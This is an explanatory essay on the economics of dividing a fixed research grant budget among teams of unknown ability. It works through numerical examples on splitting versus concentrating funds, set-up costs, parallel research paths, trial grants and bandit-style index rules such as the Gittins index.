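# How funders should divide a fixed grant budget among competing research teams of unknown ability

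## What does the funder have to decide, and what can it not see?

A grant competition divides a fixed sum of money among the research teams that apply for it. The funder may be a government agency, a foundation or a private donor. The US National Institutes of Health had a budget of around 45 billion dollars in 2022, and the European Union's Horizon Europe programme has around 95 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. Yet only about one in ten applications for a European Research Council Advanced Grant succeeds. These figures come from *Designing Scientific Grants*, in which Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) survey the economics of grants and note that economists have studied them considerably less than patents and prizes.

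The funder must divide a fixed budget among several teams, so money given to one team is unavailable to the others. It can split the money among several teams or concentrate it by giving one team all or nearly all of it. The best division depends on two facts about each team that a funder usually cannot observe. One is the team's ability, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of money and work. The other is its effort, meaning the time and energy its members choose to put in, which no contract can enforce. Economists call the funder the principal, the teams agents or contestants, and a team's ability its type.

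Funders have struggled to judge researchers' ability for at least four centuries. In the summer of 1609 Galileo, then a fairly obscure lecturer in mathematics at Padua, offered the Doge of Venice an improved telescope and hinted that the Doge could control who else got one. Carnehl and colleagues point out that this was dubious, since well-off Venetians were already buying telescopes as toys. Galileo got a raise and tenure, but a year later he was working for the Grand Duke of Tuscany, Cosimo de' Medici, to whom he had promised "such inventions as no other prince can match". Cosimo had better information than the Doge because Galileo had by then discovered four moons of Jupiter, which he named after the Medici. Cosimo could use that discovery to update what economists call his prior belief, the probability he gave to Galileo being able before he saw a result, to a posterior belief, the probability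 he gave to it afterwards.

### Hidden ability and moral hazard

A team's ability is hidden when the team knows how good it is and the funder does not. The same problem arises with used cars. Suppose half the cars on a market are sound and worth 10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are defective and worth 2,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 6,000. Owners who value their sound cars at 8,000 will therefore keep them, and only the defective cars stay on sale. George Akerlof made this argument in 1970, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) sets it out in general form. The Academy calls the cause of the problem "hidden information" and its consequence "adverse selection". A funder that offers every team the same middling terms runs a similar risk, because the most able teams may find better terms elsewhere.

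One response is screening, which means setting terms that lead able and less able teams to behave differently, which reveals their ability. Insurers do this by offering a choice between a policy that covers the whole loss at a high premium and a cheaper one that leaves the customer to bear part of the loss. Customers who expect accidents choose full cover and careful ones choose the cheaper policy, so the insurer can tell them apart by their choices.

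Moral hazard concerns what people do after they sign a contract. A driver with full insurance, for example, may become careless because somebody else pays for the damage. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the problem arises only when the parties' interests conflict and one party cannot perfectly observe what the other does. Full insurance would do no harm if drivers were equally careful whoever paid. And if the insurer could see every careless act, it could refuse to pay for the resulting damage and cover only true accidents.

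In research funding, moral hazard is the problem that a funded team may not work as the funder wishes, because the funder cannot write a contract that depends on the team's effort. The team may coast, or spend the money on a project it likes better. This can happen even when the funder sees how the team worked. The main case in *Electoral Contests with Dynamic Campaign Contributions* (Mattozzi and Michelucci, 2017) is a lobby that divides a fixed budget between two politicians of unknown ability, though the model is also intended for other uses, such as an employer allocating training. The model assumes that the lobby or employer sees afterwards exactly who worked and who shirked, but still cannot write a contract that depends on it. A programme officer may be in much the same position, fairly sure that a team took it easy but unable to prove it.

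The same grant can have both problems, and they need different solutions, because better information about ability does not make an able team work, and a hard-working team may still be the wrong one to fund.

### Grants, prizes, contests and tournaments

A funder pays a grant before the research begins, and a prize only for a result. The Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908, offered money to the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997. That worked because mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof. Much research has no such agreed endpoint, which is one reason Carnehl and colleagues give for paying up front.

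Teams that compete for either kind of money are in a contest, because they spend effort or money to raise their chance of a reward and can't recover what they spent if they lose. A school entrance exam is also a contest, since candidates who fail don't get back the time they spent studying. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023) group such exams with elections, sporting events, promotions at work and scientists' competition for grants. They point out that somebody designs each of these contests and chooses both the rules and the prizes.

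A tournament is a contest whose rewards depend on how the results rank. If a firm promotes its best salesperson, she gets the job whether she outsold the runner-up by one car or by fifty. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1979) argued that paying workers by rank rather than absolute output can be preferable in some circumstances.

The word "contest" covers two different families of models, and results from one are easily misapplied to the other. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) studies contestants who each know their own ability, while the designer knows only how ability is distributed in the population. Effort is observable, and the highest effort wins. The paper contrasts this with the older literature on tournaments and moral hazard, where everyone usually has the same known ability, effort is hidden, and luck affects the result. Models with hidden ability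 are more useful to a funder worried about picking the wrong team, while models with moral hazard are closer to the case of a funder worried that teams will slack.

### What the funder wants from the money

The best way to divide a budget depends on the funder's objective. Carnehl and colleagues explicitly take that objective as given and study only how to reach it, as does most of this literature. Three objectives matter most here.

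The first objective is to maximize total output, the sum of what all the teams produce. A funder that pays for field surveys of bird populations might reasonably choose this objective, since each completed survey adds to the map. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2025), in *Contest design with threshold objectives*, call it the most widely studied objective and note that it counts a small increase in output from a weak contestant exactly as much as the same increase from a strong one.

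A city that wants a design for a new bridge has a different aim. It will build only one bridge, so only the best design is useful to it, however good the runner-up is.

The funder may instead want at least one success, such as one vaccine that works. Each result then either meets the required standard or doesn't, and there is no added value in a second success or in exceeding the standard. Elkind and colleagues connect this objective with the innovation race, in which the required quality is fixed and the date of discovery varies. They quote an earlier distinction between such races and research tournaments, in which the closing date is fixed and the quality varies.

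The best contest design for the same contestants can depend on the designer's objective. Moldovanu and Sela find that a designer who wants the most total effort should hold one large contest for a single prize if each extra unit of effort is as burdensome as the last. With enough contestants, a designer who wants the highest individual effort does better with two divisions and a final. Many contest papers state the goal in terms of effort, as Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) do in a study of how to allocate a fixed prize. A research funder cares about results, which may not track effort when teams differ in ability.

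### Dividing 100 between two teams

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money to divide between two teams, one with ability 2 and the other with ability 1. Each team's output equals its ability times the square root of the money it receives. The square root makes returns diminish, so the abler team produces 10 with 25 units but needs all 100 to produce 20.

Suppose first that the funder knows which team is which and wants the most total output. The quantity to watch is the marginal return, the extra output that a team gets from a little more money. With this formula it equals ability divided by twice the square root of the money the team already has. At an even split, the marginal return is 0.141 for the abler team and 0.071 for the weaker one, so moving a unit from the weaker to the abler raises the total. The funder should go on moving money until the two marginal returns are equal, because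 after that any further move loses more than it gains. This is the rule of equal marginal returns. If *x* is the abler team's share, the rule requires

2 / (2√*x*) = 1 / (2√(100 − *x*)),

which gives √*x* = 2√(100 − *x*), and so *x* = 80. The abler team gets 80, the weaker gets 20, and together they produce 17.9 + 4.5 = 22.4. With more than two teams the same formula gives each a share in proportion to the square of its ability, which is why a team twice as able gets four times the money.

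An even split yields 21.2, and giving everything to the abler team yields 20. The even split does better, even though the funder knows for certain which team is abler, because the hundredth unit adds only about 0.1 to the abler team's output, while the first unit would have added 1 at the weaker team. The abler team would have to be more than about 2.4 times as able before giving it everything beat the even split, and even then some division in between would be better still.

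If the funder knows that one team has ability 2 and the other has ability 1, but thinks each equally likely to be the abler one, an even split gives the highest average output. It produces 21.2 whichever team is abler. Giving all 100 to one team at random produces 20 or 10, which is 15 on average. Guessing which team is abler and dividing the money 80/20 in its favour produces 22.4 if the guess is right and 17.9 if it is wrong, or 20.1 on average. The rule of equal marginal returns still holds, but with expected ability in place of actual ability. Both teams have an expected ability of 1.5, so they should get the same amount. If the funder thought one team had a 75% chance of being the abler, the expected abilities would be 1.75 and 1.25, and it should divide the money about 66/34.

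Knowing the teams' abilities raises output here from 21.2 to 22.4, or about 5%. An informed funder could match the even split's 21.2 with a budget of 90, so even perfect knowledge is worth at most 10 of the 100, whether it comes from expert reviews or from trial grants (early money given partly to learn which team is more able). Splitting the budget evenly instead of betting blindly on one team raises output far more, from 15 to 21.2, and costs nothing. Knowing ability is worth more when the teams differ more. With abilities of 4 and 1, the informed division produces 41.2 and the even split 35.4, a gap of about 17%.

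The results so far concern total output, and the table adds the other two objectives for the original pair of teams. The last column assumes that a team's chance of success is its output divided by 40 and that the two teams succeed or fail independently. With the whole budget, the abler team would succeed half the time and the weaker team a quarter of the time. Mattozzi and Michelucci also model the chance of success as ability times a function of money with diminishing returns.

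| Division of the 100 | Total output | Best single result | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to the abler team, 20 to the weaker | 22.4 | 17.9 | 51% |
| All to the abler team | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50% |
| Even split | 21.2 | 14.1 | 47% |
| All to one team at random (average) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38% |

A funder that wants the best single result should give everything to the abler team if it can identify it. If it can't, funding one team picked at random does slightly better on average (15) than an even split (14.1), whereas the even split does better for total output. This reversal is fragile because the first two columns assume that luck doesn't affect output. When luck matters a lot, funding a second team also gives the funder another chance at a top result. A funder that wants at least one success should split the budget if it can't tell which team is abler. If it can, an 80/20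 split and giving everything to the abler team work about equally well.

These answers depend on some generous assumptions. Returns diminish from the first unit of money, which would be wrong for a laboratory that can do nothing until it has bought an expensive machine. The funder pays everything out on a single date, so it cannot look at the first year's work before paying for the second. The teams turn money into research without making any choices, such as how hard to work, so it has not mattered so far whether they know their own ability. Mattozzi and Michelucci describe agents like these as "technologies".

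## If every team will work hard anyway, is it better to split the money or concentrate it?

If every team will work hard anyway, a funder should usually split its budget when it can't tell which teams are good, and concentrate it when research is expensive to start. When both are true, as they often are in the same grant round, the better choice depends on how much each extra dollar buys, what the funder wants, and whether the teams are likely to fail for the same reason.

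### Backing one team or two

Suppose a funder wants at least one vaccine that works. It has 100 units of money and must pay all of it out on the same day. Two teams apply. Each has a 50% chance of being able, whatever the other is like, and a team that isn't able will fail no matter how much it gets. An able team that receives *x* units succeeds with probability

1 − exp(−*ax*),

where *a* measures how fast money improves its chances. Let *a* be 0.02, so that *a* times the whole budget *B* equals 2. An able team then has a 63% chance of success with 50 units and an 86% chance with 100. The first 50 units add 63 percentage points and the next 50 add only 23.

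If the funder gives everything to one team, the chance of a vaccine is half of 86%, or 43%. If it gives each team 50, each has a chance of half of 63%, or 31.5%. The probability that both fail is 0.685 × 0.685 = 0.47, so the chance of at least one vaccine is 53%.

The 10-point gain from splitting comes entirely from the cases in which exactly one team is able, which happen half the time. In these cases, a funder that splits its money always gives 50 units to the able team, so it has a 63% chance of success. A funder that concentrates its money has a 50% chance of backing the wrong team, so its chance of success is only 43%. If both teams are able, the chance is 86% either way, and if neither is able, both approaches fail.

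When both teams are able, splitting the money doesn't change the chance of at least one success. Each team's returns diminish, which favors splitting, but a second able team also adds less than it would alone, because the first may already have succeeded. Two able teams with 50 units each both fail with probability exp(−1) × exp(−1) = exp(−2), or 14%, the same as the chance that one able team fails with 100. The exponents add up to 2 however the money is divided. So a funder that knows both teams are equally able, and needs only one success, can divide the money however it likes. If it knows that one team has an even slightly higher *a*, it should give that team everything. In the earlier example with square-root returns, by contrast, the funder wanted the most total output and did best to split the money even when it knew which team was abler.

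The same formula has a long history in search theory, the branch of operations research that deals with finding hidden objects. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) treated the general problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks. By 1961, when de Guenin published *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, the problem had been solved for cases in which the chance of detection follows this exponential curve. De Guenin considered the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere. For research funding, the curve shares the square root's drawback of ignoring startup costs.

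Splitting the money further helps, but by less each time. Under the same assumptions, dividing it evenly among three teams gives a 57% chance of at least one vaccine, dividing it among four gives 58%, and dividing it among ten gives 61%. The chance never exceeds 63%, however many teams there are.

### Set-up costs

Now suppose that each team must first spend 40 units on a laboratory before it can do any research. This set-up cost, *F*, gives *aF* = 0.8. A single team with the whole budget has 60 units left for research. If it is able, it succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−1.2), or 70%, so the funder's overall chance is 35%. If the funder splits the money between two teams, each has only 10 units left, so only a fifth of the total budget goes to research. An able team then succeeds 18% of the time, and the chance of at least one vaccine falls to 17%.

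A set-up cost creates increasing returns over part of the range, meaning that extra money buys more than the money before it. Here, doubling an able team's grant from 50 to 100 nearly quadruples its chance of success. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) make a general case that funding several projects at once need not be wasteful. They allow an exception where increasing returns like these outweigh the benefits of diversification.

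With two teams, splitting the money gives the better chance of a vaccine unless the set-up cost exceeds about 20 units, a fifth of the budget, in which case concentrating it is better. A smaller set-up cost still limits how many teams the funder should support. If each laboratory costs 5 units, it is best to fund three teams, which gives a 52% chance of success, because a fourth laboratory would cost more than the extra hedge is worth.

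A funder that knows the two teams are equally able should give the whole budget to one of them if there is any set-up cost. It can't pick the weaker team by mistake, so funding the second would add a set-up cost without any benefit.

The choice depends on the set-up cost that the funder has to cover. A team that already owns a suitable laboratory may need very little money to begin, while a new group in the same field may need most of its grant just to set up. Two programmes with equal budgets can therefore have good reason to divide them differently. The studies of returns to grant size, discussed later, give some evidence on how common such increasing returns are.

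### When more than one success is useful

Suppose the funder values every success equally, rather than having no use for a second vaccine, as it might if the teams were working on different diseases. With no set-up cost, concentrating the money produces 0.43 successes on average and splitting it produces 0.63. If both teams are known to be able, the averages are 0.86 and 1.26, so splitting is now clearly better, whereas before it made no difference. With a set-up cost of 40, concentrating is still better, with an average of 0.35 successes compared with 0.18 for splitting. But the set-up cost now has to reach about a quarter of the budget, rather than a fifth, before concentrating is better.

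Successes also differ in value, often enormously. The most profitable tenth of innovations account for between 48% and 93% of all profits in the samples cited by Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. To see how this affects the best number of projects, Scherer simulated a dartboard with 100 cells, most of them worth little and a few worth a great deal. Each dart is a research project, and a second dart in the same cell earns nothing. The average cell paid about $7,000. At $4,000 per dart, a player with perfect aim would throw 29 darts, one at each cell worth more than that, while a player whose darts land at random does best to throw at least 100.

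So a funder that can't tell which projects will pay off should back far more of them than one that can, provided that the average project is worth its cost. But Scherer's player can buy more darts, while a funder with a fixed budget can add projects only by making the others smaller. This works only if a smaller project is still worth having.

### Parallel research paths

Economists use the term "parallel-path strategy" for funding several approaches to the same problem at once. Richard Nelson studied it in the late 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force on its development programmes. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that the case for the strategy is clearest when the Air Force seeks a large technical advance, the best approach is very uncertain, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. The last condition means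 that set-up costs are low.

Nelson's 1961 article, which Scherer recounts, gives an example in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of showing that the design is easy and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, it is hard and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish one of them, choosing an easy design if there is one. The table shows the averages, and its last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting, Nelson's value for delay.

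| Prototypes built at once | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes costs less overall than building one, even if saving time has no value. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding an easy design from 40% to 64%, which saves an average of $12 million in the later stage. If delay also costs money, three prototypes are best.

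Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative: build one prototype, test it, and build another only if the first turns out to be hard. Building up to three prototypes one after another lowers the average cost to $80.4 million, less than for any number built at once, but the fighter takes 65.7 months. Parallel paths therefore mainly save time, and they are most valuable when a solution would bring large benefits every year. A funder that can wait for early results has other options, including trial grants.

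In the Manhattan Project, time mattered more than money. Scherer notes that US defence authorities at first backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. The rankings of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, supplied the material for the Hiroshima bomb, but the centrifuge proved too difficult and its production plant was cancelled within a year. A funder that backed only one of the favourites could easily have chosen the centrifuge.

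These authorities could raise more money for more paths, which a grant-maker with a fixed budget cannot do. Scherer's advice to run more paths when the stakes are higher is therefore partly advice to spend more. But the size of a fixed budget also affects whether splitting it helps. In the vaccine example without set-up costs, a funder with only 10 units has a 9% chance of success whether it backs one team or two. With 500 units, backing one team gives a 50% chance and backing two gives 75%, because a single team would have far more money than it can use well.

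### Teams that share a method

The two teams' abilities are often correlated, though we have assumed so far that they are independent. For example, two vaccine teams may rely on the same method of delivering the vaccine into cells. If that method doesn't work in humans, both teams will fail however skilled they are.

Suppose a team's success depends on its method, and each method has a 50% chance of being workable. If both teams use the same method, they are either both able or both unable, so splitting the budget gives a 43% chance of a vaccine, the same as backing one team. If they use different methods, and whether one is workable has no bearing on the other, the chance is 53%, as before. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a problem may instead have only one right approach, with nobody knowing which it is. One team's failure then makes it more likely that the other has the right method.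 If the two teams cover both candidates, 50 units are certain to go to the right method, and the chance of success rises to 63%.

A funder can therefore support many teams and still be poorly hedged. Suppose it divides the 100 units equally among five teams, but four of them use the same method. Its chance of at least one success is 50%, compared with 53% for two teams with different methods and 59% for five teams with five different methods. Extra teams on the same method help if the teams also differ in skill, but the chance that at least one of those teams succeeds can never exceed the chance that the method works.

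The most even spread isn't always the safest, either. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) compares model portfolios of start-up companies. One that leaned towards healthcare had a slightly lower risk of a poor outcome than one spread more evenly across sectors, because healthcare companies' results were only weakly related to those of the other companies. A research funder therefore needs to consider what could make several of its projects fail together, as well as how many fields or institutions it supports.

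Some duplication happens by chance. When Scherer threw 100 darts at his 100 cells, about 36 landed on a cell that another dart had already hit. If the teams favour the same few approaches, they overlap more and the payoff is smaller.

### Drawing teams to different methods

A funder that can tell from the proposals which method each team will use can choose teams whose methods differ. This is harder when outsiders can't easily judge a method, or when a team can change its method after it is funded. In those cases, the rules of the competition have to give teams a reason to choose different methods.

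Ordinary competition may do the opposite. Dasgupta and Maskin show that when the winner takes all, rivals choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two teams share a prize if both succeed, and one could switch to a less familiar method. The switch wouldn't change either team's chance of success, but would make a double success 10 percentage points less likely. The chance that at least one team succeeds would then rise by 10 points. But the team that switches would gain only 5% of the prize on average, because its rival would gain the other 5%. If the new method costs more, the team may not switch. However, Letina's *The road not taken* finds that more intense competition among firms increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication.

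A fixed prize can also lead teams to choose similar methods even when all methods cost the same. In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler represent the possible methods as points on a line from 0 to 1. One point is ideal, but nobody knows which, and a team's result is better the closer its method is to that point. If every point is equally likely to be ideal, the two teams should choose 1/4 and 3/4. The closer team will then be 1/8 from the ideal on average, compared with 1/4 if both choose the middle.

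Yet a fixed prize for the better result leads both teams to the middle. A team at 1/4 with a rival at 3/4 wins half the time. If it moved to 0.45, it would win whenever the ideal lay below 0.6, which is 60% of the time. Its rival has the same reason to move inwards, so both end up at 1/2.

Letina and Schmutzler's remedy is a bonus tournament. Once the results are in, each team asks for either a low price or a high one, and the funder buys whichever result is better value. A team can get the high price only if its result beats the other by a wide margin. Two teams with nearly identical methods produce nearly identical results, so neither can get the high price. The funder can achieve almost any degree of variety in methods, including the best one, by setting the gap between the two prices. But each team must know how good its rival's result is before naming a price, as aircraft makers might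 after a public fly-off.

The pull towards the middle also depends on the teams being interchangeable. Letina and Schmutzler acknowledge that a fixed prize would produce some variety if teams disagreed about which methods were promising. In *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, Protopappas and Rietzke (2025) model teams that each have a speciality and find it costly to work outside it. If the specialities are far enough apart and neither team has an advantage, an ordinary fixed-prize contest can achieve the ideal variety, provided the prize is small enough that the teams don't abandon their specialities. If the specialities are close together, or one team is stronger, a fixed prize can't achieve the ideal.

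A funder can also influence which methods teams choose through what it tells them. *Diversification and Information in Contests* (Lemus and Temnyalov, 2023) studies contests in which exactly one technology will turn out to be valuable. Contestants divide their investment in proportion to each technology's chance of being the right one, so a technology with a 70% chance attracts 70% of the money. The funder would usually prefer a different division. If the value of investing in the right technology grows with the square root of the amount invested, the funder would want 84% to go to the technology with the 70% chance. If the value follows the curve 1 − exp(−8*x*), where returns flatten quickly, the funder would want only 66% to go there.

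In the second case, a weak hint that one technology is better can do harm, because the teams crowd into it more than the funder would like. The funder may do better to withhold such a hint, but it should always publish conclusive evidence. For two equally promising technologies and an exponential curve, withholding a hint can help only if *a* times the investment in each technology is more than 2. In the vaccine example, where exactly one of two methods is right and each receives 50 units, this product is 1, so the funder should publish whatever it knows.

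## How much should the funder spend on finding out which team is good?

A funder that must give its main grant to a single team should usually spend part of its budget on a trial first, though far less than it would take to be sure which team is best. A trial helps the funder choose a better team but leaves less money for the main grant. In most of the examples below, the best amount to spend on trials is between a tenth and a quarter of the budget. It drops to a few percent if the funder can split the main grant among teams.

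### One test, then the main grant

Mattozzi and Michelucci study this trade-off in their model of a lobby and two rival politicians, which has two periods. One politician is able and the other has no ability at all, and the lobby's prior belief is 50% for each. If the able politician receives *x* in some period, he succeeds in that period with probability

*θf*(*x*),

where *θ* is his ability and *f* rises from zero with diminishing returns. His rival always fails. A first-period success is like a good poll and earns nothing by itself, because only a success in the second period, on election day, wins the contest. In the version without moral hazard, both politicians work hard whatever they receive.

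The lobby wants a favour from the winner. Its chance of getting one rises with the share of its budget that it gave him, and is zero if it gave him less than half.

The solution starts from the second period, when the lobby should give everything it has left to one politician. Only one of the two can receive more than half of the budget, so giving money to the other earns the lobby no favour even if he wins.

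Suppose the lobby funded one politician in the first period. If he succeeded, he must be the able one, and the lobby should stay with him. If he failed, he may have been unlucky, but the posterior belief that he is able falls to

(1 − *θf*(*x*)) / (2 − *θf*(*x*)),

which is always below one half. The lobby should then switch to his rival, provided that the first payment was small enough. A lobby that had already given away nearly half of its money could never become a generous backer of the rival, so it would stay put even after a bad poll. But a poll that can't change the decision is a waste of money, and such a lobby would have done better to toss a coin and save everything for the second period. The best first payment is therefore always small enough for a failure to trigger a switch.

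The lobby should never fund both politicians in the first period either. Suppose it gives 20 to one and 10 to the other. If the first succeeds, the lobby keeps funding him. If he fails, his rival is more likely to be the able one, whether or not the rival succeeded with his 10. The smaller payment never changes the choice, so the lobby should save that money for the second period. Mattozzi and Michelucci assume for simplicity that the weaker politician can never succeed, but say that the main mechanism also holds if he has a little ability.

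### A trial grant of 21%

A research funder usually gains nothing from having backed the winner early, so the model can leave out that benefit. Suppose a foundation with a budget of 100 units wants a vaccine, and its main grant must go to one of two teams because it pays for a production line they can't share. Only one team is capable of producing the vaccine. That team's chance of success is 0.8 times the square root of the share of the budget it receives, or 80% if it receives everything. If the foundation picks a team at random and gives it the whole budget, it has a 40% chance of getting a vaccine.

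Now let the foundation first give a share *x* of the budget to team A as a trial grant. The main grant can reach the able team in two ways. If team B is the able one, which happens half the time, A is certain to fail and the foundation switches to B. If A is the able one, the foundation stays with it only when the trial succeeds, which has probability 0.8√*x*. The overall chance of a vaccine is therefore

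½(1 + 0.8√*x*) × 0.8√(1 − *x*).

A larger trial grant raises the chance that the main grant goes to the able team but lowers the chance that this team then succeeds.

| Trial grant to team A | Main grant goes to the able team | Able team then succeeds | Chance of a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 59% | 78% | 46% |
| 10 | 63% | 76% | 48% |
| 21 | 68% | 71% | 49% |
| 30 | 72% | 67% | 48% |
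| 50 | 78% | 57% | 44% |

The best trial grant is about 21 units, which raises the chance of a vaccine from 40% to 49%. Any trial grant between 10 and 33 units comes within about one percentage point of that result. The first 5 units bring two-thirds of the gain.

This trial is useful even though it usually fails. With 21 units, team A has a 37% chance of success if it is able and none if it isn't, so the foundation sees a failure 82% of the time. After a failure, the foundation lowers its estimate of the chance that A is able from 50% to 39% and gives the main grant to B, which has a 61% chance of being the able team.

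Trials are worth less when even able teams seldom succeed, because a failure is then only weak evidence that a team is not able. If able teams had an ability of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the best trial grant would be about 10 units and would raise the chance of a vaccine only from 20% to 21%. If their ability were 1, the best trial grant would be 25 units and would raise the chance from 50% to 65%.

The foundation could pay up to 75 units to learn for certain which team is able, because the able team would still succeed 40% of the time with the remaining 25. In the earlier example, with abilities of 2 and 1, this knowledge was worth only 10 units. It is worth far more here because the wrong team produces nothing and may receive the whole main grant.

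If the foundation tests both teams with equal trial grants, the chance of a vaccine is only 45% at best, when the two grants total about 15 units. Exactly one team is able, so a test of A is also a test of B. To learn as much from two equal grants as from a single grant of 21, the foundation would have to give each team 21. That would leave only 58 for the main grant, and the chance of a vaccine would be 42%, barely better than with a guess.

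A lobby that wants favours should test far less than this. Suppose its chance of a favour rises linearly, from zero if it gave the winner half its budget to one if it gave him everything. With the same ability and the same square root, its best first payment is only 2 or 3 units, because any money it gives to the wrong politician leaves less for the right one.

### If the funder can split the main grant

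The foundation's 49% depends on the rule that one team must get the whole main grant. If the foundation could divide the money freely, it would do better to skip the trial and give each team 50 units. The able team would then always get half the budget and would succeed 56.6% of the time.

Trials still help a little. If the foundation gives each team 2 units and one succeeds, it can give that team the remaining 96. If both fail, it splits the 96 evenly. This raises the chance of a vaccine to 58.0%. If the foundation instead gives all 4 trial units to team A and then divides the rest according to its posterior belief, the chance is 57.5%.

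So the rule against testing both teams doesn't apply to a funder that can later split its money between them. A small shift in beliefs is of little use to such a funder, because it will fund both teams anyway. It benefits much more from a success that shows conclusively which team is good, and two small tests are more likely to produce such a success than one larger test.

Trial grants therefore matter most to a funder that must eventually concentrate its money. The lobby must do so because divided money buys fewer favours. A research funder needs some other reason to concentrate its money, such as a set-up cost so high that half of the main grant would achieve very little.

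### Independent teams, and more of them

Funders rarely know that exactly one of their applicants is able. Suppose instead that each of the two teams independently has a 50% chance of being able, and that the main grant must again go to one team. The foundation should still test only one of them. Even if it tested both, it would give the main grant to the team with the larger trial grant if that team succeeded. If that team failed, the other would be more likely to be able and would get the main grant, so the smaller test would again not affect the decision.

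But the test is worth much less. When team A fails, the chance that B is able stays at 50% instead of rising to 61% as before. The best trial grant falls from 21 units to about 10, and the chance of a vaccine rises only from 40% to 43%.

More applicants make testing more valuable again. With ten independent teams, the foundation could test nine by giving them 2 units each. If at least one succeeds, the foundation gives the remaining 82 units to a successful team. If all nine fail, it gives them to the tenth. The chance of a vaccine is then 51%. The tenth team needs no test because the foundation would fund it anyway if the others failed.

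That calculation leaves out set-up costs. If each trial cost 5 units to set up, nine trials would use 45 units before any research began.

Here a success proves that a team is able, and all the trials happen at once, but not every trial gives such a clear result. Two branches of statistics and computer science deal with noisier results and with testing in several steps.

### Bandit problems

A funder that awards new grants every year faces a problem similar to what mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit, if each year's results are useful in themselves as well as informative about the teams. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull uses a turn, may pay out, and reveals a little about that machine.

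Suppose team A has had one success and one failure, and team B has had ten of each. A standard way of updating beliefs uses a team's share of past successes as its estimated chance of succeeding next time, which gives both teams 50%. One more success would raise A's estimate to 67% but B's only to 52%. The funder should therefore fund A first, because it would learn more from a year of funding A and, if A turns out well, could use that knowledge every year afterwards.

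An option's Gittins index is the sure payoff that would make the decision-maker indifferent between taking that payoff and trying the option further. The rule is to choose the option with the highest index at every step. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it with a problem called Pandora's box. You have one open box worth 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. The first closed box contains 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The second contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. You may open as many boxes as you like but can keep the contents of only one.

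If you could open just one more box, it should be the first, which improves on the 10 in hand by 1 on average after its fee. The second improves on it by only 0.6. The indices give the opposite order. For the first box, the index is the sure payoff *G* at which opening the box just covers its fee, so

½ × (14 − *G*) = 1,

which gives *G* = 12. The same calculation for the second box gives 13. The rule is thus to open the second box first, and the first box only if the second is empty. This is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. The long shot goes first because a failure costs only the fee and leaves the other options intact. A funder can make the same argument for starting with a cheap test of an unlikely but brilliant idea.

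The index is convenient because it depends on one option at a time, so a funder with fifty applicants could score each separately. But this requires conditions that grant programmes seldom meet. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* gives the two conditions of the original result by Gittins and Jones. Beliefs about the options must be independent, and later rewards must lose value at a constant rate, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. The first condition excludes the case of two teams where exactly one is able, as well as teams that share a method.

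A programme that ends on a fixed date breaks the second condition, though this may matter little. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a small counterexample with two options, one more uncertain than the other. The index rule chooses the better-known option once its expected payoff is about 0.08 higher, but the best policy does so only once the lead is about 0.12. In the paper's experiments with two options and short horizons, the two policies performed almost identically.

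A more serious difficulty is that a funder can back a team it has never tested, whereas in Pandora's box you must open a box before you can keep its contents. Whenever team A failed and the main grant went to B, the foundation was in effect taking a closed box. Scully and Terenin explain that this freedom makes the problem much harder. Whether a box is worth opening now depends on what the other boxes contain, so no method of scoring each box separately is always right. The general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method to solve every case exactly. Also, paying to open a box doesn't reduce what is inside, whereas under a fixed budget every trial grant reduces the main grant.

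An index rule can still be the best system when workers need the promise of promotion before they will make an effort. In the model in *Dynamic delegation in promotion contests* (Durandard, 2023), it is best to rank these workers by an index and give one at a time a chance to prove themselves. Durandard suggests that the results also apply to the research board at CERN when it decides which team may use the colliders.

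### Looking for the best team

In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, doctors must weigh learning which treatment is better against curing the patients in the trial. A company testing face creams can ignore how the testers' skin fares and care only about the quality of the cream it finally sells. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos use this contrast in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* to introduce the second kind of problem, in which the decision-maker has a fixed number of tests, recommends one option at the end, and counts only the quality of that option. Trial grants fit this description when their results are valuable only as information.

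Audibert and colleagues conclude that it is best to test two options equally often. The foundation did better by testing only one team, but its trials were unusual because a single success proved that a team was able. If weak teams sometimes succeed by luck, a success by A doesn't prove that A is able, and the funder needs B's results for comparison.

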